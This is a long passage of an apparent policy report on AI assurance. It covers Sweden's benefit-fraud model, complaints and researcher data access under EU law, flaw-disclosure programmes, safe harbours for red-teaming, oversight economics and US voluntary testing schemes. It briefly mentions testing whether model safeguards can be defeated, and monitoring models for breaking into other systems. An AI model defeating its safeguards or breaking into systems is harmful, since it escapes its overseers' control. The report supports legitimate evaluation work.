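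### Sweden's benefit-fraud model

Journalists tested a system much like the invented benefits office's. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to score people who claimed temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. People with high scores faced a fraud investigation.

Lighthouse Reports, which also took part in the examination of Amsterdam's model, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their findings in November 2024. The agency had refused to explain how the model worked, so the reporters obtained data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency. The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the agency had chosen for investigation in 2017, about 1,000 of them at random.

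The random group showed how common errors were among claimants in general, not only among people the model suspected. The reporters found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a university degree. By 2024 the data was seven years old, so it was weaker evidence of how the model was behaving then.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency using the model took it out of use during the inspection, and IMY closed the case that November because the risks had ended, without deciding whether the model had been lawful. People the model had wrongly singled out therefore got no ruling they could rely on in their own claims.

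Others had found the problem before the journalists did. In 2018, the inspectorate concluded that the model failed to treat people equally, but the agency disputed its analysis. In 2020, one of the agency's former data protection officers warned that the agency had no legal basis for profiling claimants in this way. The evidence existed and the authorities had the power to act on it, but they left the model running for years.

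Publicity seems to have prompted IMY's inspection, which gave the agency a reason to reconsider. The agency said it withdrew the model because it needed to assess it against the EU's AI Act, which would have applied eventually even without press coverage. The reporting probably brought the withdrawal forward, but nobody can say by how much.

### Complaints and alerts under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. A complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so the advice charity could complain about the fraud tool in its own name. The authority must take complaints into account when it supervises the market, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or set a deadline for one.

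EU data protection law is stronger in this respect. If a data protection authority fails to handle a complaint, or doesn't report on its progress within three months, the person affected can take the authority to court. Claimants would probably do better to use that route for now, because the vendor and the office have few duties under the AI Act until its high-risk rules start to apply.

A different procedure covers general-purpose models. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

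Only the panel can issue an alert, so a university team that discovered a dangerous ability in a model would have to persuade the panel to take up its evidence. The procedure would not help freelancers in one city whose housing payments were wrongly stopped, because that is unlikely to count as a risk to the whole EU.

### Researchers' right to platform data

Outsiders could measure Grok's images because the images were public, but answering many other questions requires data that companies hold. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines if they are studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content.

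Academics and eligible non-profits can both use Article 40(12), which covers data that is already publicly accessible. The other route gives "vetted" researchers access to internal data, under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators assess applications for this access. They had received 49 by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some of the applications concerned AI features.

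X's treatment of AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, shows how a company can obstruct the right to public data. In June 2025, about six months before the flood of Grok images, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help detect "nudify" apps being promoted on the platform. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, saying the group had failed to show that its research concerned the risks covered by the DSA. X had sent other applicants identical text. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and got no answer. Its project was about other companies' apps, so the data might not have given any warning about Grok, but the research was clearly relevant to the risk.

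In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to failures to comply with Article 40(12). X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could have and for how long, and banned them from collecting it independently.

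X then had to propose a remedy. A board of national regulators judged its plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements, but the Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, as it explains in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to "scrape" public data (collect it automatically from the site). It has until mid-January 2027 to do this and must then submit an outside audit. Even if X meets the deadline, about 19 months will have passed since AlgorithmWatch's request.

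A company's official data tool for researchers may leave out much of what its users receive. Bekavac and Palmieri used automated test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed people around two elections, then searched for the same posts with the platforms' research tools. The minimum follower count in Instagram's tool alone excluded 49% of the posts its users had seen. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser.

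The fine led X to promise better access, but "appropriate volumes of data" could still leave similar gaps. An auditor could find most of them by repeating Bekavac and Palmieri's comparison on X, checking the data researchers receive against what users see. But the auditor might only confirm that X has an application form and answers applications promptly, which would not test X's promise. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X changed auditors after an earlier DSA audit criticised it.

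### Reporting a flaw to the developer

A tester can also report a flaw directly to the company that makes the model. Software companies have long invited outsiders to report security holes, and some pay rewards called bug bounties. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending this practice to general-purpose AI and to flaws beyond security, such as discrimination or dangerous advice.

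The process starts with a standard report form. The tester names the system and version, describes the flaw, says when it appeared and gives the steps to reproduce it. The tester also states which policy or expectation the system violated, how severe and common the flaw seems, and who could be harmed. A company can sort these reports much faster than screenshots, and another tester can later use the same details to check whether the flaw is gone.

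Longpre and colleagues propose that developers run disclosure programmes with published rules and promises of legal protection, and that a coordinating centre pass each report to everyone it might affect, because flaws often spread beyond one product. A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, and a fault in a base model can appear in every product built on it. Security researchers have had coordinators of this kind since 1988.

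The advice charity would find the form hard to complete. It could describe its clients' stopped payments, but it couldn't reproduce the fault or tell whether the cause was the model, the vendor's formula or the office's threshold. A coordinating centre might help by sending the report to all three organisations, but none would have to act on it unless some other law or a contract required it.

Companies have adopted parts of this scheme, mostly for narrow classes of flaw. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered rewards of up to $25,000 to testers who could defeat their models' safeguards on biological weapons, but testers had to apply or be invited. In October of that year, Google started a bug bounty for its AI products. The program excluded prompts that only get a model to produce forbidden content, and asked people to report those through the product's feedback button. A person who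 finds that a chatbot gives worse advice in Swahili would not qualify for any of these rewards. At the end of 2025, the industry still had no common coordinating centre.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

Testers can face a lawsuit or a closed account even when their findings are correct, because a company's terms of use may forbid probing its safeguards or scraping its site. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended an artist who had been showing that the generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

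In 2023, before CCDH counted Grok's images, Musk sued the group over how it had collected data for a study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues noted in January 2026 that an appeal was pending. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Saturday Rewind* that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned the group's head, Imran Ahmed, for criticising Musk. A large organisation may be able to bear such risks, but a local charity would probably avoid the subject.

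A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. Under a technical one, it also promises not to close their accounts for testing, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal.

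Existing protections are patchy. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy doesn't clearly extend to tests for bias, and it can't stop a company from suing. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to take legal action against outside evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. That commitment doesn't cover people who test the public product without asking.

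A company also can't authorise testing that breaks the law. In many countries it is illegal to make or possess sexual images of children, even to test whether a chatbot will produce them. The groups that checked Grok could therefore study images that users had already requested, but couldn't try such prompts themselves without risking prosecution. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised bodies run these tests.

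The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals could use them as cover. Someone caught asking a model how to make a nerve agent could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct. Researchers would have to stay within the published rules, report what they found, protect other people's privacy and avoid causing harm. The company could keep all its safeguards on, and anyone who kept or sold the recipe would lose the protection.

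That reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did afterwards. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company may need to cut off a suspicious user within minutes, long before it can learn whether the user meant to report anything. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, which would let companies act quickly against everyone else. But people who discover a fault by accident, like the Twitter users who noticed the cropping, would have no approval to show. They would need a quick appeal, judged by someone other than the employees whose product they had criticised.

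## When community and official assurance support or replace each other

Safe harbours would probably bring in more outside testers, and a government might then decide it needs fewer inspectors. Whether people would be safer as a result depends on how the two kinds of checking affect each other. They are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Economists have studied this closely for village roads and factory pollution but hardly at all for AI, so most of the useful evidence comes from other fields.

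### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the usual names for two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain or sue, and it steps in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that critics who saw few police patrols had wrongly concluded that it was neglecting oversight.

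Alarms save time because patrols spend many hours on offices where nothing is wrong. But alarms work only if somebody responds. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene than about the laws and procedures for controlling agencies.

An AI regulator can pick which systems to examine or wait for complaints. Environmental complaints in Texas suggest that complaints can direct inspectors well. In *Environmental citizen complaints*, Colmer, Evans and Shimshack studied more than 130,000 of them and found that regulators' monitoring rose sharply after a complaint. In their summary, *In brief... How citizens help expose environmental wrongdoing* (2023), they add that investigations linked to complaints were far more likely than routine ones to uncover harm.

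Routine inspections still have value. Routine inspectors visit many places where nobody has reason to complain, so they would find fewer problems than inspectors responding to complaints even if they did the job perfectly. They may also be the only people who look for hazards the public can't notice, such as an odorless gas. Many AI faults are similarly hard to notice, as the shortage of complaints under New York City's hiring law suggests.

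### The case for a third party

A regulator that has grown too close to an industry may ignore the alarm. In *Tripartism* (2018), an article first printed in 1991, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explain why this is hard to prevent. Regulators and firms cooperate best when the same people deal with each other for years and the regulator has some discretion, for example to overlook a small breach in return for a real effort to improve. But the same conditions make it easier for a firm to bribe the regulator or "capture" it, winning it over to the industry's side. The usual remedies are to limit discretion, rotate staff and have each agency cover several industries, but these also make cooperation harder.

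Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposes instead giving power to a public interest group. The group receives all the information the regulator has, sits in when the regulator negotiates with a firm, and can take the firm to court if the regulator won't. The regulator can still be lenient, but the group will see it and may object. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite predicts that without a third party "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power".

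A firm could win over the group too. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the role. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their scheme is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. For example, a tenants' association might accept a fraud tool that speeds up payments to its salaried members, even if it wrongly flags freelancers, who seldom join.

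This criticism seems right about the risk, but it applies whenever outsiders have influence, including when only companies do. California dropped its plan to give civil society and workers a formal vote, so it won't provide a test.

### A small model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can separate two questions that people often confuse: whether outsiders help find faults and whether they help get them fixed. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

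Suppose a regulator finds any given fault with probability *p*, and a community of outside testers finds it with probability *q*. If they search independently, the chance that both miss it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the chance *D* that at least one of them detects it is:

*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4. Both miss a fault with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so *D* is 0.58. Out of 100 faults, the regulator would find 30. The community would find 40, but the regulator would already have found 12 of those, so the community adds 28. As searchers, the two are partial substitutes, because the more the regulator finds, the less the community can add.

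Now let *s* be the probability that somebody corrects a fault once it is known. Multiplying *D* by *s* gives the number of corrections per 100 faults:

| | Regulator searches alone | Regulator and community search |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 30 | 58 |
| Faults corrected if *s* = 0.5 | 15 | 29 |
| Faults corrected if *s* = 1 | 30 | 58 |

Raising *s* from 0.5 to 1 corrects 15 more faults when the regulator searches alone and 29 more when the community helps, so finding faults and enforcing are complements. An advice charity can be both a substitute for a regulator's inspectors and a complement to its lawyers.

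#### If the regulator cuts back

Suppose the regulator sees the community at work and searches less, so that *p* falls to 0.1. *D* then falls from 0.58 to 0.46, which is still better than the 0.30 the regulator managed alone. If the regulator stopped searching altogether, the community would still find 40 faults. A weaker community, with *q* at 0.2, would find only 20, fewer than the regulator found alone.

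The bigger danger is that enforcement shrinks along with the search for faults. A regulator with few inspectors may be unable to confirm what outsiders report. If *s* also fell, from 0.5 to 0.3, the two parties would find 46 faults but get only about 14 corrected, one fewer than the regulator originally got corrected on its own. But if the regulator moved its inspectors into enforcement and *s* rose above about 0.63, more faults would get corrected than before the cut.

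Economists have built more elaborate models in which the parties react to each other. Feess (2024), in *On the interplay of public and private law enforcement with multiple victims*, considers a violation that would harm several people, any one of whom could prevent the harm by detecting the violation. Each victim searches too little, since the others benefit from the search without contributing to it. A public agency could inspect less to make them search more, but in this model doing so adds at most one private searcher. Langpap (2007), in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits*, models a regulator that shares enforcement with private citizens who can sue polluters. The regulator uses its full enforcement power when the expected penalty from a lawsuit is low, and relies more on citizens as that penalty rises.

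#### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that the regulator and the community miss faults independently, which is probably false for AI. *D* would be only 0.40 if the 40 faults the community found included every fault the regulator found, and 0.70 if the two never found the same fault.

Regulators and outsiders who use the same benchmark, or who both test in English, will tend to miss the same problems. A regulator that reads the fraud tool's technical documents and a charity that reads its clients' letters should miss fewer of the same problems. But both may learn little about claimants who gave up without complaining.

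Some overlap is still useful. A company can dismiss a charity's letters as a few unlucky cases, but that is harder if a regulator's own sample shows the same problem. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, an American law article, defends giving public and private enforcers overlapping authority, although many courts and scholars consider duplicate lawsuits costly and unfair.

### Village monitoring in Indonesia and Uganda

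In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested community and official checking in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for its spending at a series of village meetings.

Before construction began, randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors were certain to inspect their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. In a separate random draw, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings sent out in some villages. The invitations mattered because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and village heads could choose to invite only their supporters. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form.

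To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained, and worked out what the villages had really spent. Olken compared that figure with the villages' accounts. Some material always gets lost in building, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the money was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

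Villagers did protect their pay. In villages that received only invitations, 18% of the spending on wages was missing, compared with 37% in villages that received none. Materials made up about two-thirds of a road's cost, and theft of them did not fall. Olken suggests that incentives explain the difference, because a worker who catches someone pocketing his wages may get them back, while one who catches someone stealing gravel shares the benefit with the whole village.

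Audits had their own weaknesses. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly missing paperwork rather than proof of theft. Officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors didn't examine, since relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. (Olken can't rule out the kinder explanation that relatives worked harder.)

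The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open meeting, so voters could punish the village head themselves. In the model, the auditors raised *p* and the villagers raised *s*.

#### Evidence that audits crowd out villagers

Because Olken assigned the audits and the invitations independently, some villages got both. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They concentrated on villages where schoolchildren took the invitations home, since village heads couldn't steer those to their friends. These are the average shares of spending that went missing:

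| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools, with or without comment forms | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Village monitoring alone reduced missing spending almost as much as an audit alone, but adding it to an audit made almost no difference. Once the researchers allowed for differences between districts, inviting villagers to monitor spending reduced the missing share by 8.3 percentage points without an audit and by roughly zero with one. Villagers and auditors catching the same theft would explain only part of this. If villagers had removed the same proportion of the remaining theft in audited villages as they did elsewhere, about 13% of the money would have been missing there, not 20%.

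Gonzalez and colleagues think villagers left oversight to the auditors. Where no audit was coming, the invitations led people to raise about 0.19 more problems per meeting, a 16% increase, and made the meeting more likely to take serious action, such as agreeing that money should be returned. In audited villages, the invitations had no noticeable effect on either outcome. A villager who expects a competent auditor may reasonably decide that confronting the village head isn't worth the trouble.

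This is the most direct field evidence that official checks can crowd out community ones, but it is fragile. The reanalysis splits the villages into small groups years after the experiment, and the differences in how many ordinary villagers attended and spoke could be due to chance. The auditors also did the same work everywhere, so the data can't show whether they would have done less where villagers were active. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore say they can't determine whether the two kinds of monitoring are substitutes.

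Results for community monitoring also vary widely between experiments. In a Ugandan trial published in 2009, Björkman and Svensson tested a programme in which residents met to discuss how well their local health clinic was serving them. Gonzalez and colleagues cite that trial as evidence that such participation improves public services, but they cite a larger Ugandan trial, which Raffler and colleagues reported in 2019, as giving the idea only limited support. A national policy based on the first trial would have had disappointing results, and the same could easily happen with a policy based on a single encouraging trial of community testing for AI.

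### Public complaints in China

Some of the best evidence that outsiders can make a regulator work harder comes from China. About 24,620 large industrial plants there have equipment that measures their emissions, and the authorities publish the readings hourly. Regulators can therefore see when a plant exceeds a limit, yet more than a third did in 2019. Local regulators told researchers that politicians pressed them to protect economic growth, which encouraged leniency, but that protests over pollution could end their careers.

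For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran an eight-month experiment on all these plants in 2020. They randomly assigned about one-seventh of the plants to a control group. When any other plant broke a limit, volunteers complained about it, at most once a week. For about five-sevenths of the plants, they complained privately by message, website or telephone. For the last seventh, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. The private and public complaints used much the same wording.

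Private complaints reduced violations by about 24% compared with the control group, and public ones by about 62%. The sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions from the public group was also 12.2% lower. Plants that had broken the limits shortly before the experiment accounted for nearly all the improvement. On a few visits with inspectors, the researchers noticed that almost every large plant already owned the equipment it needed to comply. Some plants had been switching it off to save energy, so they could improve quickly when pressed.

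The complaints showed regulators that people were angry and that others could see the complaint, but they contained no new information about emissions. When the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a Weibo post, regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. In the model's terms, *p* was already close to 1, so a second searcher could find almost nothing new. The volunteers raised *s*, which is the same in the formula no matter who reports the fault.

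Regulators might have managed this by neglecting plants that nobody complained about. To check, Buntaine and colleagues made 95% of the plants eligible for complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the control group did no worse in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5% lower in those cities, although the evidence for that difference is weaker.

An AI charity would struggle to do what these volunteers did. Graduate students first checked the readings and concluded that only 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations were real, so a group that reported all of them would have been wrong more often than right. Many of the false ones came from equipment that kept running after a plant had stopped production. There is also no regulator that receives hourly figures on how many honest claimants each fraud tool flags, so people who complain about AI usually have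 to provide the evidence as well as press for action.

The politics may not carry over either. An official in Brussels or Denver has less reason to fear that a complaint will lead to unrest, though a critical newspaper article may have a similar but milder effect.

### Private lawsuits in the United States

Major American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, asked whether these suits increase or reduce government enforcement. A simple comparison could mislead because citizens may sue precisely where the government has been lax, so they used variation connected with the courts to try to isolate the suits' effect.

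They found that citizen suits led public agencies to monitor more but to impose fewer sanctions. The suits therefore complemented public monitoring and partly replaced public sanctions. Fewer public sanctions needn't mean that polluters were punished less, because an agency may sensibly leave a fine to the court when a private suit is already under way. It would be more worrying if citizens settled for a small sum and the agency then treated the matter as closed.

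This kind of replacement can't happen under the new AI laws in Illinois and Colorado, which leave enforcement to each state's attorney general. Outsiders can provide evidence, but they can't seek penalties themselves if the attorney general is too busy.

Governments sometimes do less enforcement because less is needed. Guerrero and Innes's *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* examined state laws that rewarded firms for auditing their own compliance and reporting violations, with rewards that included limited immunity from penalties and confidentiality for the audits. Using data from 1989 to 2003, it found that these protections tended to reduce both pollution and government enforcement activity. Self-auditing replaced some official enforcement here in a fairly benign way, but these firms were reporting breaches of pollution law, and an AI company often has no comparable threshold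 to report against.

### When a certificate discourages outside scrutiny

An official certificate could affect AI testers much as the promised audits seem to have affected villagers in Java. Suppose a journalist has time to investigate one of two fraud tools, only one of which is certified. She will probably choose the uncertified one. That makes sense if a competent outsider has checked the certified tool for the fault she has in mind, but not if the certificate covers something else or, like the fraud tool's CE mark, rests only on the vendor's own assessment.

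People may also respond differently to criticism of a product once it has official approval. A charity that says the tool treats freelancers unfairly might have to explain why the authorities found nothing wrong, even if they never checked how it treats freelancers.

Apart from the Indonesian data, the closest experimental evidence is a laboratory study by Kube and Traxler (2010). It tested how legal penalties affected players' willingness to enforce the norm themselves in a game about contributing to a shared good. The penalties partly displaced this social enforcement, but overall compliance rose, and at a lower cost. Losing some social enforcement can therefore be worthwhile, provided the official system works and covers the same misconduct.

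Neither study involved a certificate or an AI system, but a study with both would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same image generator, show one group a certificate saying the generator had passed an official audit, and count the faults each group reported in an hour. A third group could see the same certificate along with a list of what the auditor hadn't examined. If that group reported as many faults as the group that saw no certificate, regulators would have a simple remedy. Audit reports under California's AB 1405 will include such a list, but the public may never see it.

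Official assurance can also make outsiders' work easier. If a vendor publishes a claim that its tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants, a charity has something specific to test and dispute, which it would lack if the vendor published nothing. Whether a certificate encourages or discourages scrutiny probably depends a good deal on how much detail comes with it.

### Which conditions hold for AI

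These results suggest that outside testers and regulators are more likely to help each other under certain conditions, some of which nobody has tested for AI:

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on confirmed faults | Gujarat's regulator rarely punished small breaches, and honest audits mainly improved the dirtiest plants | Partly met; the European Commission can now fine makers of general-purpose models, but the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 |
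| Ignoring a complaint is costly | Public complaints in China worked better than private ones | Plausible after the outcry over Grok, but nobody has compared public and private complaints |
| Outsiders can see the fault and gain from its correction | Javanese villagers protected their wages but not the gravel | Often met for chatbots and image generators, seldom for hidden scores |
| Regulators don't withdraw as outsiders become active | American agencies monitored more but punished less when citizens sued | Untested |
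| Outsiders keep looking after an official check | Javanese villagers raised fewer problems when they expected an audit | Untested |

A regulator with very few inspectors has little effort to withdraw. If *p* were 0.02, the community in the model would add about 39 faults per 100, almost all of those it found. But a regulator that small would probably also struggle to confirm the community's reports and make companies act on them. Sweden's benefit-fraud model shows how long a known fault can last when nobody does this.

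It is also unclear how much regulators and outside testers examine different things. Users have found faults that companies missed, but that doesn't show how much users would add to a regulator's inspection. Regulators could find out by choosing some inspections at random, even when complaints could fill the whole schedule, and by recording whether outsiders had already reported each fault inspectors find.

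That record would also give a rough estimate of how many faults everyone had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If the regulator finds 30 faults, the community finds 40 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. If the true total were 100 but shared blind spots raised the overlap to 24, the estimate would be only 50, and the regulator would think four faults remained when there were 54.

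## Assurance where audits are voluntary or regulators are weak

In many places, there is hardly any official checking of AI for outside testers to support or replace. Britain has no general law requiring AI audits, and the US federal government relies on companies' promises. Many poorer countries lack regulators with the staff or powers to examine AI. Markets, voluntary agreements and local groups have filled part of the gap, but none can do everything a regulator with legal powers can.

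### Britain's market for assurance

British regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and equality, to AI in their own fields. The government has mostly tried to grow an industry to provide assurance. The CDEI's roadmap of December 2021 aimed for a thriving market within five years. Buyers would ask vendors for evidence, vendors would hire assessors to provide it, and the government would help with guidance, standards and training.

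The market has grown. A government study in November 2024 estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, 84 of them specialists, and that they added about £1 billion a year to the economy. It projected that this could pass £6.5 billion by 2035. But these figures measure only the industry's size, and a large industry could still miss most faults.

The same study listed weak demand among the obstacles, partly because many buyers don't understand AI's risks well enough to know what to ask for. In its 2025 roadmap, the government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. These measures should improve the supply of assurance, but they don't require vendors to buy it.

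Weak demand also makes it harder to learn anything from the fact that a product has no audit. Suppose 100 fraud tools are on sale and 30 have a serious fault. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that vendors of faulty tools are less willing to let an auditor in:

| Demand for audits | Sound tools audited | Faulty tools audited | Faulty tools among those not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
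| Strong | 60 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 25 of 35, or 71% |
| Weak | 10 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 29 of 89, or 33% |

When demand for audits is strong, a city can treat a missing audit as a warning. This gives vendors of sound tools a good reason to get audited, so the market partly enforces auditing. When demand is weak, an unaudited tool is barely more likely to be faulty than any other, so a vendor loses little by skipping the audit. A legal duty to audit would increase demand, but so might a few large councils refusing to buy unaudited tools.

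Even in a strong market, auditors mainly answer their customers' questions. The benefits office might pay to learn how many false claims the tool catches. Claimants with irregular wages, who don't buy the audit, want to know how often the tool wrongly flags them.

### Secret tests by the US government

The US federal government offers to test the most capable models itself, if their developers agree. President Trump ordered this on 2 June 2026, in an executive order published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to design a scheme with these parts:

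- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts.
- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

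The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of models. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any auditor a company could hire, and developers can't easily train a model to pass tests they have never seen. But the order requires tests of hacking ability only. A model could do well on them and still help someone make a biological weapon, or misread a freelancer's bank statement. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has to tell the public anything.

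For months, the public couldn't read the scheme's rules either. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

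In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to release the AI review framework. They came from both left and right, and included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that showing it only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help big companies capture the process. They also said Congress needed to see it while working on its own rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview.

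The letter also warned that the framework would give the government power to deny the public access to a model. That seems legally overstated, since the order creates no such power, though a company that wants government contracts might find it hard to refuse a request for delay. The worry about capture is more convincing, because officials and a few large firms are dealing with each other in private. This is close to the situation that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public interest group to monitor. The government could publish the rules without revealing the test questions.

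### The White House accord

The White House's next agreement did include outside auditors. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking that each company should set up:

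1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

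The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a specialist testing group for six months, while the other might hire a consultancy that had helped design the controls it was checking.

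Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, outside review of their work, and reports that state what they left out. Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also calls for rules and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that would probably benefit from such rules, but they are right that the rules are missing. The Gujarat experiment showed what can happen when companies choose among auditors whose work nobody repeats.

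A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the follow-up. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December the signatories agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

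On this schedule, each company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check it against. The auditor could use that month to comment on drafts, but it would then be helping to design the controls it has to judge. Because the standards are internal, a company can also make its audit easier by setting weaker ones, as in Illinois.

### The assurance divide

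Governments in poorer countries often have neither a large local market to encourage nor powerful AI companies to summon. Dias calls the result the "assurance divide". The report, which Partnership on AI published in February 2026, draws on desk research, the organisation's own working group and 20 interviews with people from civil society, assurance firms and universities. Twenty people can identify problems but can't show how common each one is, and people who work in assurance have an interest in more funding for it.

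Many of them named computing power as a major shortage. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI chip clusters, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Renting such chips from Google costs about $500 to $64,000 a month. One Stanford project that tested 30 language models in 42 scenarios paid $38,001 for access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of chip time to test the rest.

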